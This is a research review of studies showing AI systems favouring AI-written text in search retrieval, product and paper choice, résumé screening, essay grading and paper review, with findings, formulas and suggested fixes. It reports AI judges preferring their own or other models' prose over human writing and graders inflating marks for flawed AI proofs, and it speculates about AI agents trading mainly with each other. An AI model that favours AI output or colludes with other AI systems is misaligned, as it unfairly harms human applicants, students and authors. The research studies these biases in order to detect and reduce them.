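Xion and Nejdl did not establish why some training collections make retrievers favour AI text. Huang and colleagues argue that the cause is the relevance labels, because passages that people mark as relevant share surface features with AI text.

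One study tested 13 neural retrievers on 14 Cocktail datasets and measured the shares of human and AI-written documents in the top five results, giving higher places more weight. The score is the weighted human share minus the weighted AI share, so −1 means that every document was AI-written and −0.1 means a split of 45% human to 55% AI. All five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text on every dataset, but the preference was modest, with average scores between −0.10 and −0.12. General-purpose embedding models and retrievers trained without relevance labels showed no common pattern. SimCSE, which was trained without relevance labels, favoured human text on 13 datasets.

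The researchers then trained Contriever, E5 and SimCSE on MS MARCO, after which the three models favoured AI text in 38 of 42 tests. On MS MARCO's own passages, for example, SimCSE went from favouring human text (+0.384) to favouring AI text (−0.053). The training worked much better than in Xion and Nejdl's experiment. SimCSE's search-quality score on those passages rose from 0.245 to 0.630, so damage to the retriever can't explain the shift towards AI text.

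To see what the retrievers might have learned from the labels, Huang and colleagues compared MS MARCO passages that annotators marked relevant to some query with the rest of the collection. The relevant passages had lower perplexity and slightly rarer words. AI rewrites differed from their human originals in the same two ways. The researchers suggest that relevant passages often come from edited, high-quality sources, while the rest of the collection is more mixed.

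Such features help a retriever tell relevant training passages from non-relevant ones. In contrastive training, the usual method, it learns to score the relevant passage highest, and in theory the ideal score is, apart from a constant for each query,

score = log( P(passage | relevant) / P(passage | non-relevant) )

where P is the probability of finding the passage among the relevant or non-relevant examples for that query. Suppose that, among passages with the same content, 60% of the relevant ones are polished but only 40% of the non-relevant ones. A polished passage then gains log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, and an unpolished one loses 0.41. The retriever isn't making a mistake by the standards of its training, since polish really does help to predict the label.

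The retrievers' embeddings are consistent with this explanation. Huang and colleagues calculated the average difference between the embeddings of relevant and non-relevant passages, then did the same for AI-written and human-written versions. In most collections, the two differences pointed in more similar directions than random ones would.

Perplexity alone seems to matter very little. Over about 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, its correlation with the retrievers' scores was between −0.02 and −0.03, which accounts for at most about a thousandth of the variation in scores. A small figure is expected because most of the variation should come from relevance, and a weak effect can still decide which of two nearly identical documents ranks higher. But the correlation is much weaker than the −0.8 that Wang and colleagues found between averages.

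Length explains more of the preference for AI text. Most of the AI rewrites in Cocktail are shorter than the originals, and neural retrievers tend to favour short passages. When Huang and colleagues replaced these rewrites with AI versions longer than the originals, the five retrievers trained on relevance labels still favoured AI text in 64 of 70 tests, but often only slightly. The average for one of them, DRAGON, shrank from −0.099 to −0.039. A different model wrote the longer versions, so length may not account for the whole reduction.

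Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, reached a similar conclusion about labels without studying AI text. They looked for a "relevance prior", a retriever's tendency to treat certain documents as relevant whatever the query. In a small experiment, they added the marker "[X]" to 90% of the relevant training documents and 10% of the others. Retrievers trained on these documents were worse at finding relevant documents without the marker. BM25, which doesn't learn from labels, was unaffected.

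They also found such priors in three high-performing open retrievers, including Nvidia's NV-Embed-v2. A simple classifier given only a document's embedding, without any query, could often predict whether annotators had marked the document as relevant to some query. It did well on several collections but little better than chance on others, including SciFact. All three retrievers were worse at finding relevant documents when the prior was low. The gap remained when the researchers compared Wikipedia paragraphs matched on features such as length, but it was much smaller for BM25.

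Documents with a high prior tended to be complete, general explanations, while those with a low prior were more often fragments, technical details or practical instructions. Chatbots tend to write self-contained explanations, so rewriting a text with AI may often make it more like the high-prior documents. Valentini and colleagues didn't test this idea, and they caution that their results for existing retrievers don't prove causation.

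### Repairing the labels or the ranking

The evidence suggests that relevance training is the main reason so many retrievers prefer AI text. The same retriever can favour human text before this training and AI text after it, which is hard to attribute to its architecture or to language modelling. Perplexity is probably one of several surface features that retrievers learn to associate with relevance. This would explain why correcting for perplexity reduces the bias but doesn't reliably remove it.

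Labels can't be the whole explanation, because some retrievers had strong preferences before training on any labels, such as E5's for AI text on SciFact. Labels also don't fully explain the effect of training on AI rewrites. The relevant and non-relevant passages in that training both seem to have come from the same AI-written collection, so authorship couldn't have separated them. The retrievers may have become better at matching queries with the kind of prose they trained on.

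If labels are the main cause, developers should be able to reduce the bias by choosing different non-relevant examples. Huang and colleagues tested this by training BERT on MS MARCO in three ways:

| Non-relevant examples | Preference (negative = AI) | Search quality |
|---|---|---|
| Passages relevant to other queries | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| Those passages plus one similar-looking passage | −0.097 | 0.493 |
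| Only one similar-looking passage | −0.109 | 0.487 |

In the first row, annotators had marked every example as relevant to some query, so the retriever could make little use of polish to tell them apart. The preference for AI text almost disappeared, with a small loss in search quality. But similar-looking passages are also harder to reject, so the experiment changed the task's difficulty as well as the surface features. Ideally, developers would use non-relevant passages that are both hard to reject and as polished as the relevant ones.

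For retrievers already in use, Huang and colleagues propose removing the direction that separates AI versions from human ones:

new embedding = v − (v · n) n

Here v is a document's embedding, n is the average difference between AI and human embeddings, scaled to length 1, and v · n measures how far v extends in that direction. The researchers estimated n from 1,100 pairs, always leaving out the collection they were testing. Averaged over the 14 datasets, the correction left 13% to 68% of the original bias, depending on the retriever. It also reduced the preference for text by Qwen3-32B, a newer model whose writing they hadn't used to estimate n.

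On five of the datasets, this method left 51% of the bias on average, while the perplexity correction left 65%. This modest difference fits the idea that search models favour other features of AI text besides low perplexity. A single direction can't capture all of these features, since individual rewrites change a text in different ways.

Whether to correct the ranking depends partly on its purpose. Dai and colleagues point out that users may not care who wrote a good answer, but that the bias matters if a search engine is supposed to credit authors and encourage them to keep writing. Treating human and AI-written documents equally is easiest to defend for pairs like those in the experiments, where annotators saw little difference in quality.

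### From laboratory retrievers to commercial search engines

Commercial search engines use some of the same technology. Google introduced BERT into its search engine in October 2019 under the internal name DeepRank, and was using it on almost all queries a year later, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *DeepRank Is Google's Codename For BERT* (2020). Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals* describes court exhibits in which two Google engineers discuss the company's ranking signals. One of the systems it covers is RankEmbed.

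The training data may be quite different, though. The trade publication PPC Land reports that Google trains RankEmbed on data about users' searches. It adds that a September 2025 court ruling requires the company to share search logs, records of user behaviour and quality raters' scores with qualified competitors. A system that learns from such data could pick up the same bias if people click on polished pages or rate them more highly. It could also learn to favour familiar sources, which might help established human authors. Experiments with MS MARCO can't show which effect is stronger.

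The laboratory test also overstates how often the bias would matter. It ranks each human document against a rewrite of itself, so a tiny difference in score decides which comes first. Competing web pages usually differ in content, and a commercial engine also uses other signals, so a slight preference for a style would change the order less often.

The results apply more directly to systems that rank documents only by a retriever's score, such as a simple search tool for a company's files, but they vary by retriever. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a general-purpose model called BCE favoured human text on 12 of 14 datasets, while another, GTE, favoured AI text on 13. Findings for some models also conflict. Xion and Nejdl found that the finished version of E5 favoured AI text on SciFact by 23%, while Huang and colleagues found almost no preference. The two groups used different measures and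 may have tested different versions of the model. An operator can get a more relevant result by adding AI rewrites of some of their own documents to the collection and counting how often each version ranks first.

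## Choosing among products, papers and job applicants

People also ask language models to make choices such as which product to buy or which applicant to interview. The text only describes the product or person, so a model that prefers AI-written descriptions may pick a worse product or reject a better applicant. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested for this preference by having models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model.

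### Two descriptions of the same item

The researchers used 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The same five models wrote the AI descriptions and made the choices: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. For each product, the models received the title and a list of facts that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. For each paper, they read the full text without the abstract and wrote a new one of roughly the same length. For each film, they received only the title and year, so they had to write the plot summary from memory.

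The prompts for choosing resembled ordinary requests, such as recommending one paper for a literature review. The table shows how often the models and a small group of people chose the item with the AI description, in per cent:

| Items | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89 | 36 | 66 | 29 |
| Papers | 78 | 61 | 60 | 49 |
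| Films | 70 | 58 | 56 | 57 |

The preference was strongest for products, and all five models shared it. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the study's public data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* and found that each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, and GPT-3.5's between 55% and 76%.

The order of the descriptions also affected the choices. When GPT-4 had written the AI versions, Llama chose the first product 73% of the time and GPT-4 chose the first film 73% of the time, while Qwen chose the second paper about 60% of the time. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so this bias doesn't favour human or AI text, but it pulls the rates of choosing AI text towards 50%. Suppose a model automatically picks the first option in 80% of comparisons and judges the rest by content, picking the AI version in 90% of those. Its overall rate of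 choosing AI text is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, which understates its preference when it judges by content.

Żatuchin could check this for 27 of the 75 combinations of writer, chooser and type of item. Across those 27, the order of the options decided the choice for 8% to 84% of items (median 40%). The models' preference for AI text may therefore be stronger than the table shows.

### Whether the AI descriptions were better

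The human choices in the table came from 13 research assistants, six for each type of item, who didn't know which descriptions a model had written. Laurito and colleagues reasoned that if AI prose contained real evidence of a better product or paper, people would respond to it too. They therefore treated the rate at which people chose the AI text as the most that quality could justify, and counted any preference above it as bias. By this measure, the bias towards GPT-4's text was 53 points for products, 17 for papers and 12 for films, and there was no bias towards GPT-3.5's film summaries.

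The human baseline could be wrong in either direction. A model may notice useful details that a hurried reader skips, in which case some of its stronger preference for AI text isn't bias. People may also be swayed by fluent prose, which would make the measured bias too small. The film summaries are the hardest to interpret, because a model writing from memory may describe a different plot from the human summary. With only six people per type of item, the smaller gaps are uncertain, and Laurito and colleagues call this part of their study preliminary. The gap for products is so large that a bigger sample would probably not remove it.

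Human taste also depends on the type of text and on the model that wrote it. Mehrotra (2026), in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, described a study in which readers struggled to tell AI stories from human ones and often rated the AI stories higher until they learned who had written them. If people also prefer the AI version, a model's preference for it is weaker evidence of bias. This doesn't overturn the finding on products, because readers of a story are judging the writing itself, while shoppers want to know about the product. But it does mean human reactions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are a poor guide to how people would react to newer models.

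The assistants saw no author labels, so prejudice against AI can't explain why they chose fewer AI descriptions. It is also unclear how much such labels matter to readers. In *Know Your Author* (2026), short stories were rated 4.72 on average with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label. These differences could be due to chance.

Laurito and colleagues raise another possible explanation. Human writing can contain signs of the writer's class, race or nationality, which AI prose mostly lacks, and the models may have been marking down those signs rather than human writing in general. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations. The difference matters because a bias against those signs would hurt some groups of people much more than others.

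### Own text or AI text in general

Each of the five models chose between human text and text by every model, including itself. This allowed Żatuchin to test whether the models preferred their own text in particular:

own-model premium = mean AI share when a model judges its own text − mean AI share when it judges another model's text

Each model appears once as writer and once as chooser in the first mean, and equally often in the second, so differences in how well the models write and how often they choose AI text overall cancel out. The premium was 1.3 points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films. The combined premium was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

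Żatuchin checked how easily chance could produce this result by reassigning which chooser counted as each writer's "own" in all 120 possible ways. In 17 of them, the combined premium was at least as large as the real one. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a true premium of 5 points, so any preference these models had for their own text was probably much smaller than their shared preference for AI text.

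A study of this kind could easily reach the wrong conclusion in two ways. First, order effects can look like a bias against a model's own text. Llama chose its own product descriptions 19.5 points less often than those of the other models, but the order of the options decided 72% of the choices that involved its own text and only 26% of the others. Among the items where it chose the same version in both orders, its own text did 1.9 points better. Second, a standard regression that treats every choice as independent finds a highly significant own-model effect, but the results for different pairs of writer and chooser vary about four times as much as that method assumes.

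Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a business interest. If models favour the same kind of description, a seller needs only one version instead of one for each model.

Żatuchin also applied the test to a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions using a retrieved passage and an AI-written one. The premium there was 14.8 points. However, a passage that a model writes about a question repeats the answer the model would already give, so this preference may come from the match in content. The product descriptions in the experiment by Laurito and colleagues contained much less that could match or contradict a model's existing answers.

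### Résumés with AI-written summaries

Bias is more serious in hiring, because it can keep someone from getting a job. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) used 2,245 résumés that job seekers in 24 occupations had written before generative AI became common.

The models replaced only the summary at the top of each résumé, which had a median length of 50 words. Each of nine models read the rest of the résumé and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. The same model then compared its summary with the human one and picked the stronger candidate. It saw neither the rest of the résumé nor a job description, and the order of the two summaries was random. The researchers measured the bias as a difference:

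bias = P(judge picks its own summary) − P(judge picks the human summary)

Eight of the nine models had a positive bias, ranging from 26 to 98 points. Since this could reflect better writing, Xu and colleagues used a regression to control for features such as length, tone, grammar and the similarity between the summary and the rest of the résumé. The regression gives a coefficient β for the judge's own authorship, which they converted back into a difference:

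bias = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1)

For GPT-4o, β is 2.305 and e^β is about 10, so the bias is 9/11, or 82 points. With the controls, the six strongest biases ranged from 67 to 82 points. The bias was 28 points for Mistral 7B and 12 points for Llama 3.2 3B, and Llama 3.2 1B had none.

Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge picks its own summary minus the percentage in which it picks the human one. A bias of 82 points therefore means that the judge picks its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. A bias of 67 points means about 83% and 17%.

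The controls may not have accounted for an important difference in content. One applicant's own summary described a friendly, analytical person who solves network and customer problems and exceeds performance standards, but it named no qualifications or past jobs. GPT-4-turbo's version included a university degree, fluency in Twi, experience in education and healthcare, and high customer satisfaction ratings. GPT-4-turbo took these details from the rest of the résumé, which the judge couldn't see, so the AI summary gave the judge more concrete evidence of a strong candidate.

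A second experiment largely avoids this problem by having the models polish the human summaries, with instructions not to add or remove information. The bias was generally smaller, but most judges still favoured their own versions, and for some the gap remained above 90 points. If the models followed the instructions, wording alone seems to have a large effect. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) describes a stricter method, in which an automatic check rejects any rewritten résumé that loses a required fact or gains an unsupported skill.

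Xu and colleagues also hired 18 people to compare summaries. Each person judged 30 pairs, and three people were assigned to each combination of authors. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B chose their own summaries even when these people preferred the human-written one. But the people could read the original résumé and picked the summary that represented it better, while the models picked the stronger candidate from the summaries alone. The models could therefore choose a summary that oversells a candidate, even if people rejected it for misrepresenting the résumé.

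Much of the measured self-preference may be a general preference for AI prose, because the biases were much smaller when the judges compared their own summaries with another model's. With the controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text over Llama's by about 16 points and over GPT-4o's by 12. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and Llama showed little preference either way. When the researchers used the human verdicts as the reference instead, only Llama showed a clear self-preference, of 13 points against GPT-4o. Its 95% interval, 12.4 to 13.4, is far too narrow for at most 90 human judgements.

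The missing comparison is between a human summary and one written by a model other than the judge. Like the substitute answers in the earlier controls for judge error, this comparison would help show how much of the 67 to 82 points depends on the judge having written the text.

### Simulated shortlists

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B choose shortlists. In each of 30 runs per occupation, they entered five candidates twice, once with the human-written summary and once with a summary written by the model acting as judge. The judge then picked four of the ten résumés. An unbiased judge would pick two of each kind on average.

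Candidates with the judge's summary were 23% to 60% "more likely" to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in agriculture and the car trade. "More likely" refers to probability, not odds, but it could mean either a ratio or a difference. If it means a ratio, then at 60% the average shortlist had about 2.5 AI versions and 1.5 human ones. If it means the difference between two probabilities, as it does elsewhere in the paper, then at 60% the average shortlist had 3.5 AI versions and 0.5 human ones.

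The simulation could also exaggerate the effect because both versions of the same person competed for the same places. A judge that avoided choosing anyone twice would have to pick one version of each person, and even a slight preference for AI wording could then decide every place. In real hiring, differences between the candidates would decide many of the choices.

### Instructions and extra voters

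Xu and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the bias. The first was an instruction to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the résumé and to focus on the quality of the content. The second added two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and took a majority vote. The table shows the bias against human summaries, in points:

| Judge | Original | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
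| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The vote cut the bias by more than half for all three judges, but the instruction did so only for Llama. The instruction still worked better than the warning about self-preference in the news-summary experiment of Barzdukas and colleagues, where the warning corrected no biased verdicts. Xu and colleagues chose both methods to counter self-recognition, but the results don't show that self-recognition caused the bias, because an instruction to ignore whether the author was human could also weaken a general preference for AI prose.

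Adding two random votes would also reduce the bias, so the success of the vote is less impressive than it looks. If the two extra voters tossed coins, they would agree half the time and decide the result whatever the main judge chose. The other half of the time, they would cancel out and leave the decision to the main judge. GPT-4o's bias would therefore fall from 82 to 41 points, but its ability to pick the stronger candidate would also halve. The small models reduced the bias further than coin tosses would, which could happen if they share a tendency, such as choosing the first option, and so agree more often. Xu and colleagues measured only the change in bias, so an employer would need to check that such a panel still picks good candidates before using it.

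### When every applicant uses AI

As more applicants use AI, the choice of model may matter more than whether they use one. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) studied the case where every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of them, all commercial or hosted services, also scored the applications from 1 to 10. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, are small enough to run for free on a laptop.

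When the judges saw only the cover letter, they gave Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters 0.45 points more than the average letter for the same candidate, and Llama's 0.53 points less. When they also saw the CV, the largest average advantage shrank to 0.12 points. For comparison, when candidates were judged on their CVs alone, the stronger half scored 2.25 points higher than the weaker half. Xu and colleagues' results may also exaggerate the effect, because their judges saw only the summaries.

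With the CV, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above the average and GPT-5-mini scored its own 0.19 above, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own no advantage. But the panel as a whole also favoured the letters by DeepSeek V4 Flash (+0.10) and GPT-5-mini (+0.12), so only part of those two advantages is specific to the judge.

Small differences in score can still change a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues ranked the 50 candidates by CV alone and counted how many of the top 25 lost their place once the judges also read the letters. When all the candidates used the same model to write their letters, about two did, because scores vary by chance and the letters add information. Another 1.8 lost their place in the worst combination, where the top 25 used Llama 3.1 8B and the others used DeepSeek V3.2. For some judges and pairs of models, the extra loss was as high as 3.2. In practice,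 the strong candidates wouldn't all use the weakest writing model, so the typical loss should be smaller.

The judges' preferences mostly follow measurable features of the letters. All nine judges rewarded resemblance to the job advertisement, which had nearly three times as much influence as readability, the next strongest feature. GPT-4o-mini's letters were the closest to the advertisements, which helps explain why they did well on their own. The measured features accounted for the differences between writers almost as well as the writers' identities did, so there is little sign that the judges detect a hidden signature.

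That doesn't settle whether the preference is unfair. Tailoring a letter to a job has traditionally shown interest and effort, which an employer may want to reward. When a model tailors the letter, the tailoring mainly shows which model the applicant used.

The results also show why employers should test a judge on the documents it will actually read. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the judge most sensitive to the choice of writer with only letters to read, but the least sensitive when CVs were added. DeepSeek V3.2 then became the most sensitive.

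### Hiring systems in use

None of these experiments involved real applications. Pagan and colleagues used real CVs and job advertisements but matched them by computer, so nobody had applied for the job they were matched with. Studies of screening systems in use mostly address other problems, and they show that the term "AI screening" covers quite different designs.

*Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) describes a CV sorter that turns the job advertisement and each CV into embeddings and ranks the CVs by their similarity to the advertisement. People make the decisions, and the system learns from their ratings as they work. Replacing its 2020 embedding model with a newer one improved the rank correlation with reference ratings by about 0.14 before the reviewer had rated anyone, but by 0.006 after two dozen ratings. If the embedding model favours AI text, the effect on the ranking may therefore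 be greatest before the reviewer has rated many CVs, unless the reviewer likes such text too.

Similarity scoring differs from self-preference. An applicant who uses AI to repeat the advertisement's phrases may rise in this ranking because the wording matches, even if the system has no preference for AI authorship. A rewrite could also raise the score by adding skills the applicant doesn't have. Hiding the author or changing the judge wouldn't solve either problem, but checking claims against the original record would help catch invented skills.

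Other employers use language models more directly. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) describes a pilot in which a model rated features such as certifications and skill levels separately. For three weeks, the developers studied recruiters' corrections and added rules to the prompts to address recurring errors. Rating features separately may reduce the influence of style, since a certificate is the same however the applicant describes it. But recruiters' corrections are unlikely to reveal a preference for AI prose, because recruiters never see how the same person would have scored with a differently worded résumé.

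The law firm Mishcon de Reya has tried replacing its long application form with an AI chat interview. Staff review each transcript and make all the screening decisions, so no AI judges the applicants. But applicants could presumably still use a chatbot to write their replies.

Order effects are another problem for employers who have models compare applicants directly. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), all four models tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. With four résumés, the strongest was most likely to be picked when it came last. A company could therefore favour late applicants if it shows the model applications in order of arrival instead of shuffling them.

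The evidence that AI writing changes hiring in general is stronger. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Wiles and others in which algorithmic help with résumés increased the number of job seekers who were hired. Pagan and colleagues cite an analysis of the website Freelancer.com, where widespread AI use made written applications less informative and led employers to hire high-ability workers 19% less often. Neither effect requires a biased AI judge. To show that such bias keeps people from getting jobs, researchers would need to follow real applicants whose materials differ only in whether a person or an AI wrote them.

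### Who would lose

If the laboratory effect holds in real hiring, people who write their own applications would lose the most. Applicants would have to pay for a good model to get fair treatment, a cost Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". They also describe a more speculative future in which AI agents prefer each other's offers and so trade mainly with each other, leaving people who work without AI at a growing disadvantage.

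Among applicants who use AI, the results may depend on money. According to Privacy International's *Job seekers flood recruiters with AI-generated applications*, the most successful AI-assisted applicants had paid for ChatGPT, and were overwhelmingly male, non-disabled and from higher socio-economic backgrounds. They may have had other advantages, so the subscription may not explain their success. Pagan and colleagues argue that applicants who can't pay must use small models on their own computers, and every judge marked down letters written by those models. Their argument probably overstates the divide, since companies also offer free chatbots that run on company servers. The disadvantage would then fall mainly on people who avoid these services or don't know which one to use.

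AI could also hurt inexperienced applicants by making written applications less informative. In a model by Ashlagi and others, discussed in *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026), employers respond by relying more on experience, and they reject newcomers who would have done well. A fairly cheap test between the application and the interview could give those newcomers another chance.

These losses are hard to notice because employers never meet the strong candidates whom the model rejected, though they may spot a weak one who got through on a polished letter. Pagan and colleagues add that the people affected don't form a group that discrimination law protects, so the usual checks by sex or race may miss them. They suggest adding tests for this bias to the assessments that the EU's AI Act will require for hiring tools. Employers can already run a simple test by having several models rewrite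 a sample of past applications, checking that the facts stay the same, and counting how many candidates enter or leave the shortlist.

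## Grading essays and reviewing scientific papers

Employers read applications to learn about a person, but teachers and scientific reviewers assess the text itself. An AI-written essay that meets the marking criteria better than a student's deserves the higher mark. To tell bias from merit, researchers need AI and human graders to mark both kinds of essay:

excess = (AI mark − human mark, for AI essays) − (AI mark − human mark, for student essays)

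Suppose an AI grader gives student essays 1 point more than teachers do, and AI essays 3 points more. The grader is 1 point more lenient in general and favours AI writing by another 2 points. This doesn't show whether it favours its own writing over that of other AI models. Testing that would require several AI graders and essays from several AI models. Essay researchers seem to have run only parts of this design so far.

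### Essay scorers that count features

Researchers have worked on automatic essay scoring since the 1960s. The testing company ETS still uses an older system, e-rater, alongside human raters on the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. E-rater measures features such as grammar errors, word length, and the number and length of an essay's parts.

Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten models write 100 essays on each of two GRE questions. Professional GRE raters, who didn't know that AI had written any of them, scored the essays from 0 to 6, and so did e-rater. The table shows the average scores for five of the models:

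| Writer | Human raters | e-rater | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Llama 13B (first version) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

E-rater gave all ten models' essays a higher average score than the human raters did. Since e-rater agrees well with people on human essays, most of this gap is probably due to e-rater scoring AI essays too high. Zhong and colleagues explain that the AI essays had almost faultless language but shallow content. People who write without errors usually argue well too, so counting errors worked until AI could produce error-free essays with weak arguments. E-rater doesn't generate text, so it has no style of its own to prefer. It is the clearest case of a grader that rewards polish over substance. ETS points out that the problem mainly affects unsupervised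 assignments, since supervised tests can keep students from using chatbots.

Other scorers of this type behave differently. In *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation*, Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of scorer on human essays, then compared the scores they gave to 15,437 human essays and 3,023 essays written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Scorers built on language models such as BERT rated the GPT essays 10–15% higher on average, but feature-based scorers rated the human essays considerably higher. The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on which features a scorer measures.

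Bevilacqua and colleagues suggest that the BERT-type scorers preferred the GPT essays because of familiarity, as they gave more attention to certain words that occurred only in those essays. But the study didn't compare the GPT essays' scores with human marks, so those essays may have been better.

### Language models as graders

Three studies had people and language models mark the same AI-written answers, with mixed results:

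- In *Performance of ChatGPT on optometry and vision science exam questions*, a human marker gave ChatGPT's answers to one question a median of 62.5. GPT-4 gave them 70, the OpenAI model o1 gave 75 and GPT-3.5 gave 77.5. Only GPT-3.5 differed significantly from the human marker. This is weak evidence that the other two were fair, because a test that can't detect a gap of 12.5 points has little power.
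- In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025), 23 models answered 43 essay questions from the CFA exam, a finance qualification. The AI grader was stricter than the human one, who gave 5.6 points more on average.
- In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), o3-mini and Claude 3.7 inflated the scores of AI-written maths proofs by a factor of up to 22, often because they gave points for wrong or unjustified reasoning. A factor that large is possible only when the human marks are close to zero. A third grader, o4-mini, came much closer to the human marks.

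Without student answers for comparison, generous marks in these studies may reflect general leniency or failure to spot mistakes.

There is even less evidence on whether the gap grows when grader and writer are the same model. Earlier tests with rubrics found that graders favoured their own model family on some tasks, but education researchers don't always guard against this. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, used GPT-5 to assess 1,375 student essays, 1,375 essays by its smaller sibling GPT-5-mini, and three AI-revised versions of each student essay. Because they knew that AI graders can favour AI text, they analysed how much the scores varied instead of how high they were. AI help cut the variation in scores for how well the essays held together by 70–78%. Analysing variation doesn't fully avoid the problem, since a grader that gives nearly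 all polished essays a top score will also reduce the variation.

### Whether AI essays meet the criteria better

Human readers sometimes prefer AI essays too. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed scores for 30 Korean essays, six by students and 24 by four models. Three university students of Korean language and literature graded the essays on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The AI essays averaged 71.8 points and the student essays 53.4.

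Spelling and a suitably formal tone together accounted for 8.2 of the 18.4 points. All three readers gave every AI essay full marks for spelling. The student essays did best on natural phrasing and originality of content, but the readers agreed much less about these qualities. The rubric also allotted half its points to expression, compared with 10 of 45 in the official Korean framework it drew on.

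An AI grader that put the AI essays well ahead would be applying this rubric correctly, so any unfairness to students would come from the rubric. But the sample is tiny, and the readers weren't fully blind. They had helped design the rubric after learning who wrote an earlier set of essays, and they guessed the author of each essay while scoring it.

### Students who lose marks

AI graders also respond to style when students write all the essays. A team led by the University of Cambridge (2026) tested three AI systems, including the versions of Claude and ChatGPT current in April 2026, on more than 750 psychology essays from three British universities. The systems chose the same degree band as the examiners 35% to 65% of the time. They undervalued the best essays and overvalued the weakest. They also gave higher marks for length, complex sentences and a wide vocabulary, and the team calls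 them oversensitive to such features. This would probably penalise students who argue well in plain prose and reward those who use a chatbot to make a weak argument sound sophisticated.

AI graders may also mark down students who write in a second language. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a Llama and a Qwen model marked essays with informal language or non-native phrasing lower than people did. Style made little difference in maths, but nearly every maths answer got close to full marks, so a bias would have been hard to see. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) also found AI graders strict on the mechanics of writing. One suggested reason is that the prompt didn't give the writer's age or first language, so the models may have applied the standard of an ideal native speaker.

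Evidence on ethnicity is limited. The Hechinger Report describes a study in which ETS researchers compared GPT-4o's scores with human ones on 13,121 student essays. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) reports that, on a scale from 1 to 6, the model marked Asian American students 1.1 points lower than people did, and white, Black and Hispanic students 0.9 points lower. The Hechinger Report cautions that one study doesn't prove a consistent bias. FutureEd reports the opposite tendency in the older e-rater, which inflated the scores of test-takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong on an English test for foreign students.

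AI graders can do well on technical exams. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026) tested 171 combinations of model and instructions on a computer-vision exam that 570 students took. The best combination was off by 1.64 points out of 35 on average, while two human graders differed from each other by 2.61. Selecting the best of 171 overstates the accuracy, however. Small changes in the wording of the instructions also made a large difference. When the researchers added "never give partial credit", two of the three models they examined stopped grading.

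### AI reviewers and AI-written papers

In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, models tended to choose papers with AI-written abstracts. A reviewer reads and scores the whole paper, so style should matter less. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. DeepSeek models received each paper's keywords, searched for related work, devised a study and wrote a paper of their own. A model predicted the results instead of running experiments, and the researchers capped each claimed improvement at the size reported in the matching human paper.

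Another model then played the roles of three reviewers, the authors who replied to them, and the chair who summed up. Scores ran from 1 to 10, and a paper needed an average of 6 to be accepted.

| Reviewer | Score: human papers | Score: AI papers | Accepted: human papers | Accepted: AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
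| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

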